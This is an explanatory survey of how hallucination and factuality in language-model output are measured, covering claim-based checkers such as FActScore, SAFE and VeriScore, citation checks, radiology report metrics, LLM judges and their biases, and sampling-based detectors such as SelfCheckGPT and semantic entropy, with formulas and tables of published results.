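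CHAIR covers only 80 kinds of object and ignores colors, actions and numbers. It also needs a complete list of the objects in the image. The available labels marked dining tables but not coffee tables, so Rohrbach and colleagues also accepted any object that people had mentioned in their reference captions. A caption can get a perfect CHAIR score by naming very little, which is why *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also reports recall, the share of the image's objects that a caption mentions. CHAIR is still in use, for example in *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026).

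### Relations in Wikipedia text

Goodrich, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing The Factual Accuracy of Generated Text*, applied a similar idea to text. They trained models to extract facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Brad Pitt, born in, 1963). Their metric compares the triples in a generated summary with those in the reference:

Factual accuracy = candidate triples that match the reference ÷ candidate triples whose subject and relation also occur in the reference

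If the reference is "Brad Pitt was born in 1963" and the candidate has 1961 instead, five of the six words match and ROUGE-1 is 0.83. The candidate's only triple has the wrong object, so its factual accuracy is 0.

Goodrich and colleagues tested this by swapping dates, places and people in the opening sections of Wikipedia articles. The swaps should have lowered accuracy to about 31%. ROUGE-1 still gave 97%, while their main extraction model gave 65%, which is also too high but much closer to 31%.

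On real summaries the advantage nearly disappeared. Four people rated the accuracy of 30 summaries drawn from all kinds of Wikipedia articles. ROUGE-2 had a correlation of 0.44 with their ratings, and the main extraction model had 0.31. A version that skipped sentences without named entities reached 0.45, but with so few summaries, the difference between 0.44 and 0.45 isn't meaningful.

The metric recognizes only a fixed set of relations, such as birthplace and profession. It also ignores any triple whose subject and relation the reference lacks, so it can catch a wrong birth date but not an invented award. To catch an invented award, a checker has to look beyond the reference.

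### From a text to a score

FActScore and SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) use large language models to break text into claims and look each one up. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) compared biographies with Wikipedia in *FActScore*. Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE in 2024 to cover more subjects, along with LongFact, a set of prompts on 38 topics that ask for long factual answers. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) describe both methods in *VERISCORE* and propose VeriScore as a successor.

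Suppose a model writes "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2021. It is a triumph of modern medicine." The full procedure has six steps:

1. Split the text into atomic claims: "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine", "The approval came in 2021" and "It is a triumph of modern medicine".
2. Make each claim self-contained. The second becomes "The approval of the first Ebola vaccine came in 2021".
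3. Drop claims that are not worth checking or cannot be checked, here the one about a triumph.
4. Retrieve evidence for each remaining claim.
5. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim. It supports the approval but not the year.
6. Aggregate the verdicts. One of two claims is supported, so the precision is 0.50.

FActScore's automatic version leaves out steps 2 and 3 and retrieves passages from Wikipedia. SAFE includes both steps and runs five Google searches per claim before a language model classifies the claim.

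FActScore is the share of supported claims:

FActScore of a text = supported claims ÷ all claims

A system's score is the average over the texts in which it answered. Min and colleagues assume that nobody could dispute whether the evidence supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the evidence does not contradict itself. They chose biographies because these assumptions hold reasonably well there.

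About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims, so scoring each sentence as simply supported or unsupported would have hidden part of the result. Annotators checked biographies of 183 people and scored InstructGPT at 42.5%, ChatGPT at 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, at 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from about 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

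### False claims and missing claims

FActScore measures only precision, so a system can improve its score by writing less. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which a filter meant to remove doubtful claims from an answer deletes everything. The usual measure counts the empty answer as factual, so the paper also reports how many answers still contain a claim.

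SAFE adds a form of recall. Let S be the number of supported claims in a response, C the number of all its claims and K the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain:

Precision = S ÷ C

Recall at K = min(S ÷ K, 1)

F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0 if S = 0

If a response has 40 supported and 10 unsupported claims and K is 64, its precision is 40/50 (0.80), its recall is 40/64 (0.63), and its F1 is 0.70. The table compares this response with two others.

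| Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision | Recall at 64 | F1 at 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 48 | 25 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Precision and recall show that the response in the top row is accurate but short, while the one in the bottom row is fuller but makes many unsupported claims. Unlike ROUGE, these measures don't penalize a paraphrase as long as the claim is judged correctly. A false claim lowers precision, and leaving out a true claim lowers recall.

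F1 again combines the two faults, and the three responses above score almost the same. When S is no greater than K, F1 simplifies to 2S ÷ (C + K). This is the same form as ROUGE-1 F1, with claims in place of words and K in place of reference length, so it rewards guessing in the same way. Adding ten claims, only four of them true, to the response in the middle row would raise F1 from 0.70 to 0.71 while lowering precision from 0.80 to 0.73.

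The F1 also depends on the choice of K. *FactAlign* (2024) uses 100, which would lower the F1 of the middle response to 0.53. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims that models make in each domain. For LongFact, that is 32, which would raise the F1 to 0.89.

Recall at K is also a cruder measure than recall against a reference, because it counts true claims whether or not they are the right ones. A biography with 64 true claims about a president's pets would have perfect recall. A checker would need a list of what the answer should contain to notice that the biography never mentions the presidency.

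### Agreement with people, and cost

Min and colleagues paid people about $4 per biography to split the text into claims and check them. Two annotators gave the same label to 88% to 96% of claims, depending on which system wrote the text. In the automatic version, InstructGPT splits the text and another model checks each claim. The table shows the score each system would get under several ways of checking the claims.

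| Source of the verdicts | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| ChatGPT without evidence | 82.1 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| ChatGPT with Wikipedia passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| Llama 7B with passages and a word-probability check | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Retrieval helps, since ChatGPT without evidence accepted most of the false claims. But the error rate of under 2% that Min and colleagues report is for the best method for each system. The Llama method had an error rate that low for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, but its estimate for PerplexityAI was 9.9 points too low.

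Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can also cancel out in the error rate, because it is the difference between two averages. Random guessing misses InstructGPT's score by only 7.5 points, although it cannot tell a true claim from a false one. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged individual claims better than Llama did, even where its overall estimate was worse. Comparing systems and finding false sentences may therefore require different checkers.

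*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that SAFE's verdicts on individual claims matched the majority of three annotators, who could search the whole internet, 84.5% of the time. Checking one response with SAFE cost $0.49 and took almost 29 minutes. The study's own checker, BAFE, agreed with the annotators more often, cost less than a seventh as much and ran over four times as fast. It ran one query per claim instead of five and searched Wikipedia before Google.

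An agreement of 84.5% is hard to interpret by itself. If 85% of the claims in a set are true, a checker that accepts everything will agree with people about as often.

Chen and colleagues found that small entailment models judged claims as well as or better than language models did, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

### Where the steps go wrong

Splitting a text into claims can remove the context needed to check them. From a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, FActScore extracted "His notable film credits include The Game", which cannot be checked without knowing who "His" refers to. SAFE rewrites such claims and checks their relevance, but Song and colleagues found these extra steps slow. Processing 100 claims with GPT-4 took 35 minutes, and the relevance check also removed some claims that could have been verified. VeriScore instead gives the language model each sentence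 along with up to three sentences before it and one after, so that the model can write complete claims from the start.

Splitting text too finely inflates the score. SAFE divided one passage into separate claims that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. It also extracted "3.2 is a number" from another text. If a response makes four substantial claims and two are false, its precision is 0.50. Adding four trivial true claims would raise it to 0.75.

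Opinions and figures of speech have the opposite effect, because a search finds no support for them. VeriScore therefore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. It extracted about two claims per sentence from biographies but only 0.03 from fictional stories.

Three annotators compared the claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from the same texts and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments. The instructions favored VeriScore because annotators had to choose the list with the least unverifiable content. To save time and money, Song and colleagues also ran SAFE without its relevance check, which might have removed some of the bad claims. The result still supports the narrower conclusion that VeriScore's extraction step produces cleaner claims than SAFE's.

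Better extraction does not help if the evidence is missing. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 extracted claims using up to ten search results for each:

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 3% |
| Inconclusive | 135 | 42% |

VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported. Of those 144 claims, only 9 conflicted with the evidence. One claim VeriScore marked unsupported was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. An extensive search by Song and colleagues found no evidence for or against this. A low score can therefore mean either that a system invents things or that it writes about poorly documented subjects.

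The evidence can also be wrong or inconsistent. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims and found that in one case Wikipedia contradicted itself about a film director's awards. Three others were annotation errors, typically because the fact was missing from the person's own page.

Some claims cannot be split. For example, a text might state that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 championship solidified his reputation as a martial artist. Evidence that he won and that he had this reputation does not show that the win solidified it. Claims averaged 12 words in answers to everyday questions and 7 in biographies, and long claims like this one are often judged inconclusive.

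VeriScore remains in use despite these problems. *VeriFastScore* (2025) presents a faster version, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs the original method with GPT-5.

### Checking the cited source

LongFact has become too easy for leading models. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that GPT-5 models hallucinated on only around 1% of LongFact claims, even without web search. The paper attributes such low rates to topics that the web covers well. It also notes that SAFE uses only the short snippets in Google's results, so it may miss evidence deeper in a page or misread an ambiguous snippet.

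The HalluHard benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model asks two follow-up questions, and the tested model must cite sources for its factual claims. Outside programming, a claim counts as hallucinated if its citation is wrong or if the cited source does not support it.

A language model extracts each claim with its citation and searches for the source up to five times, stopping when it has enough evidence. The program then downloads web pages and PDFs, selects about 1,500 words of relevant text and requests a verdict on the claim. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but wrote that the set covers time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

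The table gives hallucination rates in percent.

| Model | Research | Medical | Legal | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 52.8 | 50.3 | 71.8 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 75.3 | 74.0 | 33.5 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, web search | 52.6 | 48.8 | 35.6 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 44.8 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 29.6 | 29.2 | 33.0 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
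| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.1 | 85.9 | 46.0 | 31.7 | 61.9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 88.6 | 88.1 | 55.7 | 74.6 | 76.8 |

A true claim with a wrong citation counts as a hallucination here, so the 60% rate for Claude Opus 4.5 without web search is not the share of what it wrote that was false. Fan and colleagues also chose subjects where detailed knowledge is rare. The programming column measures the share of responses that contain at least one invented package, import or function call, so the averages mix rates per claim with rates per response.

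On the research questions, web search cut the share of claims with a wrong reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 thinking. But even with web search, the cited source did not support 29.5% of Claude's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models often could not open the PDFs they cited. Readers therefore cannot treat a citation as evidence that a claim is true. Min and colleagues found the same in 2023, when PerplexityAI cited sources for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

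Two postgraduates checked the HalluHard judge on ten responses with about 120 claims. They agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. The judge matched their consensus 87.9% of the time, and SAFE matched it 81.8% of the time, a difference of about seven claims. Reading full documents probably helps, but the sample is too small to show by how much.

### Findings in radiology reports

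Radiology is a useful test of claim-based metrics because a chest X-ray report consists largely of statements that a finding is present or absent. A system can invent a finding or miss one, and either mistake can harm a patient.

Several metrics extract the findings from a generated report and from a radiologist's reference, then compare them. RadGraph F1, for example, extracts clinical terms and the relations between them. It then averages the F1 for the terms and the F1 for the relations (*Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering*, 2024). Newer metrics such as RadFact, GREEN and CRIMSON use a language model to check entailment between the two reports or to count clinical errors.

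*RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) compared these metrics on ReXVal, a dataset of 50 X-ray studies with four candidate reports each. Six radiologists had counted the errors in every candidate report. The table shows how often, between two reports on the same X-ray, each metric gave the higher score to the one with fewer errors; guessing would give 50%.

| Metric | False findings | Omissions | Both |
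|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 42.2 | 49.1 | 45.1 |
| ROUGE-L | 46.1 | 51.9 | 50.2 |
| BERTScore | 56.0 | 55.3 | 57.5 |
| RadGraph F1 | 67.2 | 49.7 | 65.3 |
| RadFact | 76.9 | 55.8 | 72.6 |
| GREEN | 71.4 | 68.5 | 73.9 |
| CRIMSON | 77.7 | 68.7 | 76.9 |
| RadRef | 69.8 | 70.2 | 73.1 |

BLEU and ROUGE-L did no better than chance at detecting either false findings or omissions. RadGraph F1 and RadFact detected false findings fairly well but not omissions, a difference that a single overall score would not show.

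BLEU did better in earlier results on the same dataset. *ReFINE* (2024) reports a Kendall correlation of 0.345 between BLEU and radiologists' judgments (Kendall's measure, like Spearman's, compares rankings). But this figure pools reports on different X-rays. Schwartz and colleagues found that report length alone had a correlation of 0.546 with the pooled error counts, because longer reports leave more room for mistakes. That is slightly higher than the 0.527 that *RaTEScore* (2024) reports for its own metric of clinical terms. When Schwartz and colleagues compared only reports on the same X-ray, BLEU's correlation was −0.09.

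ReXVal may put BLEU at an unusual disadvantage, because its candidates are real reports about other patients, selected for scoring highly on one of four automatic metrics. Schwartz and colleagues therefore had two radiologists mark errors in 100 AI-written reports, and compared reports across different X-rays. On false findings, CRIMSON agreed with the two radiologists' rankings 75.8% and 76.0% of the time, compared with 47.4% and 62.7% for BLEU. GREEN and RadGraph F1 did no better than BLEU overall, and on omissions BLEU matched or slightly beat CRIMSON. Extracting findings therefore did not guarantee an advantage on real AI output.

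Schwartz and colleagues' own metric, RadRef, needs no reference report. Like CHAIR, it compares the text with the image. A vision-language model estimates the probability p that each of 69 findings is present, and another model records whether the report asserts, denies or does not mention it. Before weighting by clinical importance and confidence, each finding contributes:

- p − 0.75 if the report asserts it
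- 0.25 − p if the report denies it
- 0 if the report does not mention it

In one case, the image model gave a probability of 0.80 for fluid around the lung and 0.36 for a widened mediastinum, the central part of the chest. The radiologist's report mentioned the fluid, which contributed 0.05 to its score. An AI report omitted the fluid and said the mediastinum was widened, which contributed −0.39. Because RadRef uses the image, it can detect a finding that both the reference and the candidate omit, which no comparison of two texts can do.

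RadRef's 73.1% in the table leaves out the many pairs of reports to which it gave equal scores. With half credit for ties, its agreement was 64.3%, 8.3 points below CRIMSON's. RadRef also relies on the image model's probabilities, which may be wrong. It does not score severity or side, so a report that places a collapsed lung on the wrong side of the body could score as well as the correct one.

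## Language models as judges, with and without a reference

Claim-based checkers use a language model for separate steps, such as extracting claims or comparing one claim with a web page. An LLM judge can also grade a whole answer in one step. The grade doesn't depend on matching words, but it still depends on what the judge can compare the answer with.

### How a judge is set up

A researcher sets up a judge by writing a prompt that contains the answer to be graded, any comparison material, a rubric that defines each grade, and usually some graded examples. The judge returns one of a fixed set of verdicts for each answer, and an ordinary program counts the verdicts.

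| What the judge gets besides the answer | What it can check |
|---|---|
| The question | Whether the answer agrees with what the judge learned in training |
| The question and a reference | Whether the answer means the same as the reference |
| The request and a source document | Whether the document supports the answer |

Judging without a reference is the weakest setup for finding false statements. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 grade answers to math problems. It failed in 14 of 20 cases with an ordinary prompt, in 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and in 3 when they gave it, as a reference, a solution it had produced separately. GPT-4 could solve most of the problems, but the wrong answers in the prompt had misled it.

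Researchers can also combine several judges by majority vote or averaging their scores. If three judges each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But language models are trained on much of the same text, so they tend to share some mistakes and the gain is smaller.

### Grading by meaning against a short reference

*Measuring Short-Form Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wei, Karina and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with one reference answer each. A judge grades every answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The "not attempted" grade separates "I am not sure" from a wrong answer, which ROUGE cannot do. SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned set of 1,000 questions from 2025, kept the same three grades.

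*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI-testing firm Artificial Analysis, applies a similar scheme to 6,000 harder questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The tested models cannot use search or other tools. They are told to give only the answer and to treat admitting ignorance as better than answering wrongly. The judge can also give a fourth grade, "partially correct", to an answer that is accurate but not at the right level of detail.

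The table shows three examples from the judge's instructions, slightly shortened, with the ROUGE-L score each answer would get.

| Question | Reference | Answer | Verdict | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which acronym denotes a certain research tool? | NAS | The acronym is NAS, which stands for Network of Action Situations | Correct | 0.17 |
| Which county contained the farm in a 1963 court case? | Faulkner County | The 79-acre farm at issue was located in Polk County, Arkansas | Incorrect | 0.15 |
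| Who proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment? | Carl Ginet | I am not aware of who proposed it, but it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet | Not attempted | 0.20 |

The ROUGE scores are almost equal, and the noncommittal answer scores highest. The judge's verdicts depend on the claims in each answer. The first example also shows that an answer may add information missing from the reference, so this rubric avoids the false alarms that Valjakka and colleagues traced to faithfulness prompts. But the rubric doesn't specify what to do if the added information is false.

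The rubric is less clear about numbers. It accepts "100.2 million" when the reference is "100 million", but counts "28.1 million" as only partially correct when the reference is 28. It also accepts 1.75 for a height of 1.73 meters, although another rule requires numbers to be correct to the last significant figure. A judge could reasonably grade such answers either way.

Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge because it agreed more closely with manual grading than the three other models they tried, including GPT-5. They give no figure for that agreement.

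A judge that relies on a reference repeats any mistake in the reference, because it has nothing else to check the answer against. GPT-5 wrote, filtered and revised the questions, working from authoritative publications. In its October update of the question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised some questions that were ambiguous or wrong. Jackson and colleagues also warn that questions written by GPT-5 may favor related models.

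### Wrong answers and declined questions

Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and declined answers, and n their total. AA-Omniscience reports:

Accuracy = c ÷ n

Hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) ÷ n

The hallucination rate is therefore the share of missed questions that a model answered wrongly, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. Suppose two models each get 50 of 100 questions right. Model A answers 45 of the remaining 50 wrongly and declines 5, while model B answers 5 wrongly and declines 45.

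| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Hallucination rate | 90% | 10% |
| Omniscience Index | 5 | 45 |
| SimpleQA F-score | 0.51 | 0.65 |

The two models have the same accuracy, but model A gives nine times as many wrong answers. The F-score in the last row is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. It simplifies to 2c ÷ (n + c + i), which has the same form as ROUGE-1 F1 and rewards guessing in the same way. Model B could raise its F-score by guessing whenever its chance of being right exceeded about 32%.

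The Omniscience Index subtracts one point for a wrong answer, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely right than wrong. With a penalty of k points, the break-even chance of being right is k ÷ (1 + k). Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version might subtract half a point instead, which would lower the break-even chance to one in three.

A model can get a low hallucination rate by declining every question. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined nearly every question it could not answer. A model that declined every question would also do well on the Index, where its score of 0 would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the 2025 paper.

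The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. If model B learned the answers to 20 of the 45 questions it had declined, and still gave 5 wrong answers, its rate would rise from 10% (5 of 50 missed questions) to 17% (5 of 30). The rate therefore needs to be read together with accuracy.

### Results from fall 2026

The current version has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page lists accuracy and the hallucination rate as separate parts of the firm's overall index, with accuracy weighted twice as heavily. The next table shows three leading models around the end of October 2026.

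| Model and effort setting | Omniscience Index | Accuracy | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 54 | 59% | 5% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 48 | 65% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 46 | 68% | 22% | 69% |

The Index scores, Carbon's hallucination rate and Fable's accuracy come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page. The 50% for Opus comes from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The other figures follow from the formulas. Because the published scores are rounded, Fable's rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 73%.

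Fable answered the most questions correctly but gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Carbon. A developer whose users cannot check the answers would probably prefer Carbon, while one who verifies every answer might prefer Fable. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on the page, at 4%.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol in mid-November, both at maximum effort. Only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than Astra. All these models score far above those of late 2025, when the best Index score was 4.8 and GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%.

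It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's latest model guesses more than the one before. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used the older questions. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy. Dropping a question that a model answered correctly lowers its accuracy but doesn't affect its hallucination rate, because that rate excludes correct answers. But the update also added questions, which could have changed the rate in either direction.

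There is little sign that developers have trained their models on the published questions. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991 and differed by only 0.2 points on average.

### Checking a long answer against a document

A judge can grade a summary of a long contract by comparing it with the contract instead of a reference. FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind released in December 2024, works this way. It has 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens, and the tested model must base its answer on that document alone.

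Three judges from different developers (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original version) grade each answer in two stages:

1. Does the answer adequately respond to the request? If not, it fails.
2. Does the document support every claim that needs support?

The score is the average over the judges. Without the first stage, a model could score well by writing "The contract covers several topics", which is faithful but useless. Such a sentence would also score well on claim-based precision.

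The second stage gives no partial credit, so longer answers are more likely to fail. If each claim has a 99% chance of being supported and errors are independent, an answer with 10 claims passes 90% of the time and one with 50 claims passes only 61% of the time. A model can therefore still improve its score by giving the shortest answer that counts as responsive.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind expanded the benchmark into the FACTS Benchmark Suite, which has 3,513 examples. The suite includes a new version of the grounding test and adds factual questions answered from memory, questions that require web search and questions about images. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score at launch, 68.8%. The suite also reports a separate score for each of the four parts, which shows whether a model fails to use a document or lacks the knowledge to answer without one.

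Artificial Analysis now applies a similar double check to legal work. Its version of a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey has 120 private tasks in which AI agents read case documents and write memos or other legal texts. Originally, a single judge graded each text against a list of criteria. The current version uses three judges and also checks the text against the case documents. A memo that meets every criterion but contains a material hallucination gets no credit. Good coverage therefore can't make up for an invented fact, as it can in an average or an F1 score.

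FaithJudge, from *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), gives the judge examples of other models' summaries of the same article, with the hallucinations marked by people. These examples show which details models tend to get wrong. The method can rank new models without new human labels, but only on articles that people have already annotated, so it suits a leaderboard better than a live system that has to check answers about new documents.

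### Agreement with people, and known biases

On overall quality, language model judges often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 and human experts preferred the same one of two chatbot answers 85% of the time, compared with 81% for pairs of humans. But those experts judged general helpfulness. On whether an answer was hallucinated, the judges in the study by Valjakka and colleagues at best came close to the agreement between the two human annotators.

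The wording of the prompt also matters, as Valjakka and colleagues found when they compared the two rules. Researchers can state the intended rule explicitly and test the prompt on human-labeled examples. These steps help strong judges more reliably than small ones.

Judges may also favor answers from their own model. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than human raters did, and Claude's margin for its own answers was about 25 points. They considered the data too limited to establish the cause. On FACTS Grounding, judges rated their own models' answers about 3 points higher on average.

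Using judges from several developers reduces this preference but doesn't remove it. If one of three judges adds 3 points to its own model's score, the average still rises by 1 point, which can decide a close ranking. A model whose developer supplies no judge gets no such bonus. A cleaner remedy is to use a judge unrelated to any tested model. Valjakka and colleagues included Qwen2.5-7B for this reason and did not base their main conclusions on models' judgments of their own answers. An unrelated judge is harder to find when a leaderboard covers every major developer.

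Length also biases language-model judges. Zheng and colleagues padded chatbot answers by repeating their lists in different words, which added no information. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model each preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, while GPT-4, a stronger model, preferred it in 9%.

Researchers can also correct for length statistically. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fits a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the difference in length and other factors, then estimates what the preference would be if both answers were equally long. This raised the correlation with rankings based on human votes from 0.94 to 0.98. Before the correction, asking the same model to be brief or wordy moved its win rate between 23% and 64%. Afterwards, the range was 42% to 52%.

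Correcting for length suits judgments of preference better than judgments of truth. A longer answer may contain more false claims, and the correction could hide them. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience mostly avoid this problem because their questions call for short answers.

### Hallucination rates from developers

Developers also use judges in their own reports. For the 2025 GPT-5 system card, which describes the model's safety tests, OpenAI had a language model with web access extract factual claims from answers and check them. OpenAI reported the share of claims that were wrong and the share of answers with at least one major error. People who checked the same claims agreed with the judge 75% of the time. OpenAI's own review of the disagreements suggested that the judge had often found errors the people missed.

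Such figures can change with the details of the evaluation. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that the model's reported hallucination rate had dropped from 4.2% to 2% within hours. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%, so it went from about three times Astra's rate to almost five times. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the post would give its best estimate of the available models' performance.

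OpenAI's 2% and the 51% that Artificial Analysis measured for the same model do not necessarily conflict, because AA-Omniscience uses questions chosen to be difficult, allows no web search and leaves correct answers out of the denominator. The denominator alone can make a large difference. If a model answers 96 of 100 questions correctly, gets 2 wrong and declines to answer 2, then 2% of its responses are wrong, but its hallucination rate by the AA-Omniscience formula is 50%.

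## Detecting hallucination from the model's own samples

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and usually draws one at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If the training data repeated a fact often, one answer tends to get most of the probability. If the model never learned the fact, the probability tends to spread over several plausible answers. Some detectors treat this spread as a sign of hallucination, so they don't need a reference or a source.

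*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) tested an early form of the idea by sampling 200 answers to each question and measuring how much they varied. The variation helped predict which answers were wrong, but larger models also gave more varied correct answers. On a set of programming tasks, variation became a worse predictor as models grew. Comparing the answers' meanings instead of their exact wording partly solves this problem.

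### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, had GPT-3 write a short encyclopedia article, then sampled 20 more articles from the same prompt. They scored each sentence of the first article by how well the samples supported it, and tried five ways of doing so:

- BERTScore: find the most similar sentence in each sample and average the similarities.
- Questions: write multiple-choice questions about the sentence and count how often the samples lead to a different answer.
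- Single words: find the word in the sentence that is rarest across the samples.
- Entailment: average the probability that a sample contradicts the sentence.
- Prompting: ask a language model whether each sample supports the sentence. If 14 of 20 do not, the score is 0.70.

Annotators labeled all 1,908 sentences in 238 articles, mostly about people, and found errors in 73% of them. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision over all cutoffs. Random guessing would score 73.0 for detecting sentences with errors and 27.0 for detecting sentences without them. The last column gives the Pearson correlation with human scores for whole articles.

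| Method | Finding sentences with errors | Finding accurate sentences | Correlation, whole articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0 | 27.0 | – |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.57 |
| BERTScore | 82.0 | 44.2 | 0.58 |
| Questions | 84.3 | 48.1 | 0.61 |
| Single words | 85.6 | 58.5 | 0.65 |
| Entailment | 92.5 | 66.1 | 0.74 |
| Prompting | 93.4 | 67.1 | 0.78 |

Most sentences contained errors, which made the score of 93.4 easier to reach. On the harder task of finding entirely wrong sentences in articles that were not wholly invented, prompting scored 53.2 and guessing scored 29.7.

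Counting single words worked better than BERTScore here. A name that appears in only one of 20 samples is suspicious, and counting can detect it without a model of meaning. But counting needs many samples. Its correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.29 when Manakul and colleagues replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. Prompting improved from 0.78 to 0.86 with the same paragraph, so good evidence, when available, is a better basis for checking than samples.

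Prompting also requires many queries, about 160 for an average article, because each of its eight sentences is checked against 20 samples. Using four samples worked nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.76. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) points out that the method cannot locate the wrong words within a sentence because it scores whole sentences.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure the spread of meanings in three steps:

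1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore go together.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, where p(g) is the share of answers in group g:

Semantic entropy = −Σ p(g) × ln p(g)

Suppose a model is asked ten times when the FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine, and it answers 2019 seven times, 2018 twice and 2021 once. The entropy is −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1), or 0.80 nats, the unit for entropy with natural logarithms. If all ten answers had different meanings, the entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the highest possible value for ten samples.

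This is the "discrete" version, which needs only the text of the answers. The standard version also weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two performed similarly.

They tested six open models on five sets of questions and used GPT-4 to identify wrong answers by comparing them with references. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy without the grouping step and a classifier trained on the models' internal activations both scored 0.69. Showing the model the other samples and asking whether its answer was true scored 0.70. When Janiak and colleagues re-evaluated several detectors using an LLM judge, semantic entropy averaged 0.76 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral.

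The grouping step can fail. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in two others. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the answers went into different groups and a correct answer looked uncertain.

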